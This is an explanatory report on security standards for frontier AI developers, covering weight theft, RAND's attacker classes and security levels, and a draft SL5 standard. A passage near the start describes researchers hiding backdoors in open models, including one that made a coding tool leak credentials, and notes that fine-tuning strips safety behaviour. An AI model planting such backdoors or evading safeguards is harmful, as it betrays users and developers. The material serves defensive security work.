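# Security standards for frontier AI developers: what they would require, how to verify them, and why voluntary promises are hard to judge

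## Model weights, training infrastructure and the promises to protect them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Security standards for these developers are published requirements for protecting their most capable models, and the facilities that train and run them, against theft and tampering. Since 2023, such companies have promised governments and the public that they will keep their models secure. But there is still no commonly agreed standard for how much protection is enough, and outsiders have few ways to check what a developer has done.

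Developers have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, but governments took an interest because the damage from a theft might extend beyond the company. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, argued that future models may pose risks to national security, and that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could then have consequences far beyond its employer. RAND also accepted that developers cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences. Much of the difficulty in setting a standard is that the public has a stake in details it should not see in full.

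### What a thief would take

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights. Running the model also requires its architecture, a comparatively short description of how the numbers fit together. Anyone who has both does not need the developer to run the model.

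Copying a model's weights costs far less than training the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research, and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are fragments of words, and a thousand of them make roughly 750 words). These figures describe models from 2023 and are out of date, but a thief still pays only to run the model. For a model of this size, that means owning or renting a good number of specialised chips.

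Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the thief can easily make further copies. Unlike a stolen bank card, which the bank can cancel, stolen weights work on any suitable computer without anyone's permission. RAND counted at least one such leak, and perhaps a second, involving a model that ranked among the best of its day. It based this count on press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

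Anyone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. In joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA say that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can weaken the built-in protections without reducing the model's performance. Their guidance concerns weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen weights.

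### Theft, tampering and misuse

The technical word for stealing weights is exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the environment meant to hold it. In public discussion, it often appears alongside two other problems that need different defences.

Tampering means changing a model's file in place, or changing the code or data from which the developer will make the next model. The developer still has a model but can no longer trust it. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, in a model that Alibaba had published. When the model ran inside a coding tool, the backdoor made it leak a project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in another model by changing about 0.02% of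 its parameters. Both teams worked on open models that they could edit freely, so the experiments show how small a harmful change can be, but not how easily an attacker could get the access needed to make one inside a frontier developer.

Testing the model's behaviour is a weak defence because a tester is unlikely to find the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signing, which lets a recipient confirm that a file matches the one its maker published. Signing can detect changes made after the file was signed, but if an attacker has already tampered with the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a corrupted model.

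Customers can misuse a model through a paid interface without breaking in. Most reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), an online service that takes in a request and returns the model's answer. A customer who asks for help with a cyberattack is abusing the service, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can filter the request, monitor the account and close it. Misuse and theft can overlap, however. RAND groups "mimicry" of weights with theft, and a customer who collects enough answers to train an imitation has arguably taken part of the model without accessing the weights file.

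RAND's 2024 work covers only theft, copying and mimicry, not tampering or API misuse. Anyone who uses it to write a standard will need another source for requirements against tampering.

All of this concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private. Once weights are openly released, anyone can download and modify them, so guarding particular copies is no longer useful, and adding safeguards becomes the job of whoever runs the model.

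### The assets

A developer has to protect five kinds of asset: the weights, the training code and data, algorithmic insights, keys, and the data centre. The data centre is part of the training infrastructure, which also includes the chips, networks, code and staff access used to train and run models.

Weights are the most concentrated of the five and among the easier to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an outgoing copy is large enough for the developer to notice or block. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so the developer can keep the file behind an interface that resists copying. However, RAND notes that a commercial model has to be available online at all hours, so its developer cannot keep it on a disconnected system.

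Training code and data are harder to keep secret. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could reveal it from memory. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so others have it too. For these assets, tampering may be a greater worry than leaks, because one altered line of code or one poisoned batch of data could affect every model later trained with it.

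Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that improve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A competitor who obtains the latest techniques therefore gets more from the same chips. Insights leak easily because they are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The RAND team counted 44 ways to obtain them. RAND's earlier report counted 38 for weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote that report. The experts consulted for the 2026 paper rated human approaches,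 such as cultivating an employee, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Someone who steals weights can also extract some of the algorithmic innovations from them.

Keys are the passwords, access tokens and cryptographic secrets that unlock a developer's other assets. Encrypted weights are only as secure as their decryption key. A developer can replace a stolen key, unlike stolen weights, but a new key doesn't protect files the thief has already unlocked.

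The data centre matters because weights have to be in a usable form on the machines that run them. Someone with access to those machines, whether a technician, a contractor or an intruder who controls the management network, may be able to steal the weights, alter them or shut the service down. If a developer rents its computing power, some of the people with authorised access work for another company.

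### Controls, standards, audits and certificates

A security control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to weights. Many such controls address the insider threat, which is the risk that someone steals, leaks or sabotages something they have legitimate access to, either willingly or under pressure such as blackmail.

A security standard is a published set of requirements precise enough for two competent assessors to reach the same verdict. In an audit, someone examines an organisation against stated criteria; in a third-party audit, an independent body does this with access to non-public information. An organisation that passes may receive a certificate, which declares only that a defined part of the organisation met a named standard at a given time. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope,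 customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the market for them, but the warning applies to assessments by any firm.

Remote attestation is a signed statement that a piece of hardware produces about its own identity and the software it is running, which others can check at a distance. In a security report, it is easy to confuse with what accountants call "attestation", which is a kind of professional opinion.

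### What developers have promised

The main promises, in order of date, are these:

- **July 2023:** The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which a first group of companies made in July and a second in September, include a promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights.
- **From September 2023:** Anthropic, and then OpenAI in December, published safety frameworks, which are a developer's own policies linking dangerous model capabilities to safeguards, including security.
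- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies repeated the promise about weights at a summit in Seoul and undertook to publish safety frameworks, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- **September 2026:** President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page joint pledge of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

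All four began as voluntary commitments, meaning public promises with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. The first three deal with protecting models, but the 2026 accord's list of areas for internal controls, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, covers what models can do and whether they break into other systems. The list does not include theft of weights.

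### When outsiders can check a promise

An auditable obligation is a binding duty that meets four conditions. It has criteria, so everyone knows in advance what would count as failure. Someone outside the responsible team can inspect the evidence, such as logs, settings and test results. An examiner has the competence, access and independence to reach an unwelcome verdict. Failure to meet the obligation has a consequence.

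Developers can appear to meet the third condition without doing so. Desai gives the example of an assessor who helped design the controls under review, which leaves the assessor's objectivity open to question. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories of the 2026 accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies.

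Two sentences that a developer might publish show how the conditions work. The first shortens the 2023 promise, whose full text has more detail about access.

| Condition | "We invest in cybersecurity" | "No single person can copy the weights, as tested yearly by an outside assessor" |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Any spending satisfies it | One person who manages to copy them refutes it |
| Evidence | Budgets and invoices | Access lists, key settings, logs, records of attempts to copy |
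| Examiner | None | An outside assessor, once a year |
| Consequence | None | None |

An accountant could use invoices to confirm a developer's claim about its security spending in an afternoon. But invoices don't show whether the spending worked, so the claim could be just as true of a company whose weights are about to be stolen.

The second sentence is far better, but a standard would still have to settle several points. Two assessors could disagree about whether "single person" includes an administrator at the company that rents out the data centre, whether half the file counts as a copy, and whether "the weights" include intermediate versions saved during training. A yearly test also leaves about eleven months in which someone can change the settings.

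It also lacks a consequence. A law, a contract or a regulator would have to supply one, such as a duty to report a failed test within a set number of days and to suspend access to the weights until the developer has fixed the fault. General law offers a partial substitute. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that companies which depart from voluntary commitments may face claims for unfair or deceptive practices, or action by the US securities regulator if the departure amounts to a material misrepresentation. But a claimant has to show that the statement was misleading, which is much easier with the second sentence than with the first, so vague wording makes a developer harder to sue as well as harder to audit.

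Even with a penalty attached, the second sentence might be too weak. Two employees working together, or a team of intruders, could copy the weights without making it false. Whether that matters depends on who is likely to try.

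## Deciding which attackers to defend against

Whoever writes a security rule must decide which attackers it should withstand, such as two colluding employees or a team of hired intruders. That requires a way to rank attackers, from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services. RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and then described five levels of protection to match the classes. The SL5 Task Force, which drafts controls for the highest level, takes its name from that scale.

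### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The resources behind a single operation determine its class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Expertise | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional skill | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable | Own hacking tools |
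| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Hacking, spying and physical operations | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of public knowledge | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

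Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has the access the syndicate is trying to gain. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the safeguards only partly overlap. The colluding employees therefore belong in OC3. A developer that prepares only for OC2 has not prepared for them, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

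The classes rank operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random and may count as OC3 when it spends months on one victim. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. An assessor worried about a particular state therefore has to judge how high a priority the model would be for that state.

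AI may move attackers up the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes that he expects AI models to strengthen adversaries with few resources. RAND's definitions already allow for this, because they cover any operation "comparable to" the stated team. One person whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3, whatever the budget. But an assessor who relies on the examples from 2024 will undercount the attackers in each class.

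### From attack vectors to security levels

An attack vector is a technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. RAND's 38 vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers looked for evidence that each vector had been used in a real attack. If they found none, they still included the vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in secret.

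RAND then scored each pairing of a vector with an attacker class from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs other techniques to take them. Amateurs score above 1 on only ten of the 38 vectors, while OC5 attackers score above 1 on all 38 and reach 5 on twenty.

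A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. The table below gives the scores for finding and exploiting a single zero-day, next to the number of independent security layers that RAND lists at the matching security level.

| Attacker | Score | Chance of success per operation | Independent layers at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Up to 20% | None specified |
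| OC2 | 2 | 20–40% | None specified |
| OC3 | 4 | 60–80% | Two |
| OC4 | 5 | Over 80% | Four |
| OC5 | 5 | Over 80% | Eight |

An amateur with a few days will probably not find such a flaw, a skilled individual with a few weeks might, and ten professionals with months probably will. OC4 and OC5 have the same score because both would almost certainly succeed. They differ on a separate vector, access to many zero-days, where OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5. Software updates cannot remove a flaw that nobody has reported, so RAND relies on layers of defense, where an attacker who breaks one still faces the next.

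Under RAND's rule, a defence belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1, so defences against single zero-days should start at the second level. That level includes outside reviews and payments to people who report flaws, but the independent layers start only at the third. RAND adjusted the lists of measures through repeated rounds of expert comment, so nobody could reproduce them from the scores alone.

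The rule's cut-off is also generous, because RAND treats an operation with a score of 1 as probably infeasible, even though that score can mean an almost one in five chance of success. The scores also describe single operations. If an OC2 attacker has a 30% chance of success and five such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real attempts on the same system are not fully independent, since they may all fail for the same reason, but a score of 2 should not reassure a developer that many people want to steal from.

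The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND worded the top level more cautiously, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A level has two parts, a goal (the attackers it should stop) and a benchmark (the measures RAND estimates are the minimum needed to reach the goal). A developer that implements every measure on the SL3 list has met the benchmark, which is evidence, but not proof, that it can stop an OC3 attack. RAND said the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A standard that requires "SL3" needs to specify whether it means the goal or the benchmark.

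### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The others included government security specialists, industry figures and independent AI experts. RAND asked for estimates, showed the experts draft scores, collected their corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. The researchers rejected any claim that known attacks contradicted.

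Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore be based on few opinions. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are not mathematical averages, and the table does not show how widely opinions varied.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, where the stakes are highest, and least of all about large numbers of zero-days and side channels, which are signals such as electromagnetic emissions that leak from working hardware. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges by public cases will therefore underestimate the strongest attackers.

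RAND made other choices that raise the scores. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences, and it scored each class by its most capable member. A frontier developer with a serious security team should do better than the table suggests. The scores are a reasonable guide to which attacks a developer should plan for, but an assessor cannot multiply them to get a probability of theft.

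### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights. They kept the five attacker classes and nine categories of attack, listed 44 vectors, and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Six of the vectors are new, including watching or listening from outside a building, reading over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation, and the risk from former employees.

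Size explains much of the difference. If a developer's hardware let no more than one megabyte per second leave the system that holds the weights, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out, which would give the security team time to notice. A page of code describing a new training method would take a few thousandths of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important ideas in the field are also among the most compact. Their example is the attention mechanism, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. It is part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

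From SL2 upwards, developers keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. They cannot do the same with insights that researchers need for their work. RAND's alternative is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, developers informally limit insights to the teams that need to know them. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised staff, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a severe restriction in a field where researchers often make progress by combining ideas.

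Stolen weights are useful immediately, but only as one particular model, whereas a stolen insight, such as a better training method, can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Using the insight takes chips, data and engineers, so rival companies and states probably have the most use for it, although a poorer thief could sell it to them.

The scores in the two studies are not comparable, even though both run from 1 to 5. In the 2024 study, a 5 means a success rate above 80%. For the 2026 study, twenty experts at a May 2025 workshop answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 in that study seems to reflect how many experts answered yes.

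### Choosing a level

RAND's researchers describe the protection that a given asset would need against a given attacker, but they leave others to name the asset and the attacker and so choose the security level. An assessor can do this by considering what the model can do, who would want it, and how long the protection takes to build.

A developer might expect that in two years it will train a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Well-resourced terrorist groups would want it, and RAND places them in OC3, so SL3 is the minimum. If the model will also be unusually good at finding software flaws, intelligence services will want it too. SL4 is enough if stealing it would be one of the many ordinary operations they run each year, but the developer needs SL5 if the model would be among the few targets they care about most.

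The protection has to be ready when the weights first exist, which is during training and before anyone has fully tested what the model can do. The assessor finds the latest safe starting date by subtracting the time needed to reach the required level from the date the weights will first exist. If the developer in the example needs SL4 and a suitable facility takes three years to design and build, it should have started a year ago. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but a developer that must climb several levels within a few years should begin the slowest items early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks among the slowest.

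An assessor should also repeat the exercise for each asset. For example, the same researchers describe a developer that aims for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. The weakest route to an asset determines its real security level, so excellent software security is of little use if a technician can be bribed or a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server.

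### Whether SL5 is attainable

In 2024, RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Its researchers thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo similarly argued in his essay that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operations.

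By August 2026, however, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that developers or governments could already build purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models, using proven technologies. The proposed design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

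This is an advance on the 2024 verdict, but a narrow one. The claim rests on a design that nobody has yet tested against a state, and it covers only inference (running a finished model), not training. Research groups change their software constantly, which is hard to reconcile with a facility whose software is fixed. A developer might therefore protect a finished model at SL5 while training the next one in a facility well below that level.

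Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme both suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which gives this view some support. Even when a network is cut off from the internet, the central measure of SL5, OC5 attackers still score 4 for getting in digitally. Other experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against all attackers.

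Neither extreme is persuasive. An intruder who gets into an isolated network still has to get a file measured in terabytes out of it, and SL5 requires only that a defence stop most top-priority operations. But no public evidence shows how often a state would fail against such a system, and an assessor who certified SL5 today would be certifying a design and a list of measures rather than a demonstrated result.

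### Whether SL5 is worth its cost

Those who want SL5 in place before AI research is automated worry that a state could steal a model that can do AI research, run as many copies as its chips allow, and use them to develop a better model. A stolen chatbot is a useful product, but the weights of a model that can do research would have the lasting value that RAND attributes to insights, and a leading state could well make stealing them one of its few top priorities. Preparing for SL5 takes years, so a developer that waits until it has such a model will be too late.

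Nevo asks for less than this. He wants the US government to lead a two- to three-year programme that would make SL5 available as an option, without requiring anyone to use it yet. He argues that developing the tools would not slow AI progress. He also doubts that companies will develop them unprompted, since they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind rivals who spend less on security. Even making SL5 available would be expensive, as Nevo puts the cost of full-scale facilities in the tens of billions of dollars.

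Others object to the effect on research. At ISL5, staff could not work remotely on protected insights, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed about these burdens but disagreed about whether the benefit justified them. RAND's earlier interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

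Setting separate security levels for weights and insights removes part of this dispute. Strong protection for weights need not slow most research very much, because most staff can work through a restricted interface, but strong protection for insights restricts what researchers can say to one another. A developer could reasonably commit to SL5 for its most dangerous weights and stop at ISL3 for most of its know-how. It would accept that a capable state may learn some of its methods, but the state would still need the chips and engineers to use them.

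### If open models are only four months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, a state that fails to steal a model can download a similar one for free about four months later. Protecting that lead therefore doesn't seem worth tens of billions of dollars.

Better algorithms give a threefold gain each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together these multiply effective computing power by 15 a year, or roughly 2.5 over four months. For many models, a lead of that size is commercially useful but hardly justifies housing researchers on site. Nor do insights that rivals will soon find for themselves. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others may stay valuable for years,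 so an average lag is a poor guide to any particular secret.

The objection is weaker for the models that prompt discussion of SL5. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so the estimate leaves out the lead of any model that a developer uses only internally. The lag also depends on someone choosing to publish a comparable open model. If a model could help people make biological weapons, the developers of open models might hold back an equivalent, or a government might stop them from releasing it. And if AI comes to do much of the research itself, a four-month lead could amount to far more than a factor of 2.5.

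Even a four-month delay has some value, because a developer whose model finds serious software flaws could use that time to help the software's owners fix them before attackers have a comparable tool. A similar free, open model also does not protect a hospital or ministry against tampering, such as a backdoor that an intruder has planted in the closed model it uses.

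## Writing security requirements for weights and data centres

A security level needs requirements that a developer can build to and an assessor can check. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts a first set for SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The drafters belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project inside a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 engineers and security specialists, including some from frontier developers, work on the task force's technical side.

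The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which means it adapts that catalogue by adding guidance and filling in values.

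The draft applies to "covered models", which are models the developer itself has judged capable enough to need SL5. It also covers related research and the data that goes into and comes out of those models. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is more valuable for in-house research than for serving customers. That assumption shapes several requirements, especially the limit on how much data may leave.

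### How far SL5 is from a good corporate programme

SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, is already demanding for an ordinary company. RAND's list includes a well-funded outside team that attacks the system with access to its design and code, decoy systems that reveal intruders, and frequent searches of the premises. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given in May, that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This was an informal impression, and developers may have advanced since.

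A company can reach SL3 largely by locking down the buildings, chips and working habits it already has. SL5 replaces many of them.

| Area | RAND's SL3 | The SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Weights on centrally managed servers, possibly in a secured cloud | No connection to any outside network; weights in a further isolated enclave |
| Output | A limit on requests per set of credentials | A hardware cap on everything leaving the enclave |
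| Code with access to weights | Simple, with as little outside code as possible | Tested and signed code only |
| Approval | Several people approve sensitive access | Two people, including one top-tier custodian |
| Staff | Training and an insider threat programme | Five tiers of vetting; escorts in secure zones for all but the top tier |
| Buildings | Locked or guarded; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Windowless, shielded zones modelled on government intelligence facilities |
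| Chips | Security-minded purchasing | Chips that keep secrets from their own host computer |
| Suppliers | Software inventory; suppliers as secure as the developer | Hardware inspection, vetted supplier staff, duties passed on to subcontractors |

### Isolated networks and weight enclaves

The draft puts all work on covered models onto an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. Weight enclaves are smaller isolated networks within it that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them, including those for training, inference and studying a model's internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the air-gapped network can send requests to a model and receive its answers, but they cannot open the weights file.

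This arrangement is meant to stop remote hacking. An attacker on the internet can't reach the isolated network directly, and one who gets onto it through an infected drive or a bribed employee still has to cross the enclave's boundary.

Isolation is inconvenient for researchers, who cannot look up a paper or download a software library on the machine where they do protected work, because anything from outside must first pass through a screening area. They do not all have to move to the data centre, however. The developer can extend the isolated network to an office in San Francisco, for example, if it builds that office to the same physical standard. Thiergart said in her talk that persuading leading engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard, so staff acceptance of the scheme may depend on this concession.

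Links between sites then become a target. The draft calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row on each link, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Any enclave traffic that leaves a secure zone must also travel through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. US government rules for secret intelligence facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

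An assessor can check isolation fairly directly by tracing the cables, comparing them with the network plan, and trying to reach an outside address from inside the network. Purchase records and validation certificates show whether the two encryption devices come from different makers. These checks show the network only as it was on the day of the visit, so the assessor would also want a record of every later change.

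### The bandwidth cap in numbers

A model in an enclave still has to send out its answers to be useful, and an attacker could use the same channel to send out the weights. The draft therefore requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. This is meant to make stealing the weights take impractically long, even if the attacker has defeated every other defence without being noticed. RAND lists a similar limit from SL4 upwards.

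The calculation is a single division:

cap = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable copying time

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. For copying the file to take a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the cap on outgoing data must be about 32 kB per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that cap allows about 8,000 tokens a second.

The result is sensitive to assumptions that a developer might overlook.

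| Situation | Cap per enclave | Time to copy | Tokens per second per enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² bytes, one enclave | 32 kB/s | 1 year | 8,000 |
| Thief compresses the weights by half | 32 kB/s | 6 months | 8,000 |
| Same compression, cap lowered to compensate | 16 kB/s | 1 year | 4,000 |
| Two enclaves with full copies, each leaking half | 32 kB/s | 6 months | 8,000 |
| Model ten times larger, one enclave | 320 kB/s | 1 year | 80,000 |

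Compression is a realistic worry because storing each parameter in half a byte usually leaves a model somewhat worse but still useful, and developers often do this themselves to cut running costs. A careful developer would therefore calculate the cap from the smallest version worth stealing. It would also count all enclaves together, since the draft allows several at different sites and a thief could take a different part of the file from each.

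These times assume that the thief can use the whole line. In practice, the model's real answers would take up much of it, and the thief would have to hide the weights among them. If monitoring caught any excess traffic greater than a tenth of the cap, copying would take ten years. But a developer should not rely on monitoring when setting the cap, because the cap is meant to limit theft when monitoring has failed.

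### Why the cap suits research better than public service

At 8,000 tokens a second, an enclave can send out about 690 million tokens a day. That is around 345,000 tokens each for 2,000 researchers, more than anyone could read in a day, but only about seven tokens, or five words, each for 100 million public users. The public could not use a covered model directly anyway, because the isolated network has no outside connection. In 2025 Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

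Automated research is harder to fit under the cap than use by human researchers. If 100,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 5 million tokens a second, more than 600 times the cap. Most of that output would have to stay inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, and placing systems that need a lot of data within the enclave. The covered model could also send out a short experimental plan for a less capable model outside to develop in detail.

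The same numbers help explain why the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. A cap that researchers would hardly notice would shut down a popular chatbot, so the harm to legitimate use depends heavily on what the developer wants the model to do. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they require other controls when the weights are not.

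The cap also doesn't protect small secrets such as algorithmic insights and encryption keys. At 32 kB per second, a 32-byte key can be sent out in a thousandth of a second. The cap doesn't apply to a storage drive carried out in someone's pocket either, so it depends on guards and searches at the door.

To test the cap, an assessor can run a program inside the enclave to send out dummy data as fast as possible, then compare the measured rate with the stated limit. The assessor should repeat this on every route out, including maintenance connections. The underlying NIST control already requires exfiltration tests, but the draft lets the developer choose how often to run them.

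### Training across several sites

Developers sometimes want to train one model in several data centres, for instance because no single site has enough power. The sites must then keep exchanging corrections to the weights, and one full set of corrections can be as large as the weights. A single exchange of 10¹² bytes would take a year under the cap calculated above.

The draft confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives, under guard. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a courier could carry the resulting corrections between sites once a day. They concede that distributed training might be infeasible under this rule.

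Whether the rule is necessary is one of their main open questions. If several encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance link against a state, a developer could connect its enclaves. If not, it would need one site large enough for its biggest training run, and it would have to know that before choosing where to build. Developers are signing contracts for sites now, so if a standard leaves this question open for long, their choice of sites will settle it by default.

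### Signed code only

A weight enclave runs only programs that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. An intruder therefore cannot simply start a program that reads, compresses and sends out the weights. The rule also stops a well-meaning researcher from running a tool that someone else has tampered with.

This may be the most disruptive requirement in the draft for researchers. Someone studying how a model works usually types a command, checks the result and decides what to try next. The draft bans interactive programming in the enclaves, so they would have to write each step in advance and wait for it to pass testing. Researchers may still try out unreviewed code outside the enclaves. Experiments that AI models write for themselves also run there, on confined machines with few privileges.

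The amount of code is another obstacle. Leading developers can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to IFP, a US think tank. Nobody can review that much code thoroughly enough to stop a state attacker, so a developer would have to cut the software in the enclave down to a small core. Thiergart argued in her talk for radically simpler systems, but she also listed the design of simplified training software as an open question.

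The rule is easier to check than to follow. An assessor can try to run an unsigned program and confirm that the machine refuses it, then compare the log of programs that ran with the approved list. The quality of the reviews done before programs are signed is harder to judge, but the assessor could plant a harmful change in a program and see whether the reviewers catch it.

### Two-person approval

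The draft requires two authorised people to approve any sensitive operation on a covered model or on the keys that protect it. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a custodian from the highest staff tier. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a secret between the two people so that neither can act alone.

Requiring two people to approve an action stops a single employee who is corrupt or under threat, or an outsider who has stolen one person's credentials, but not two employees who collude. The NIST catalogue suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder to arrange. The requirement also makes researchers wait, especially when something breaks at night and the second person is asleep.

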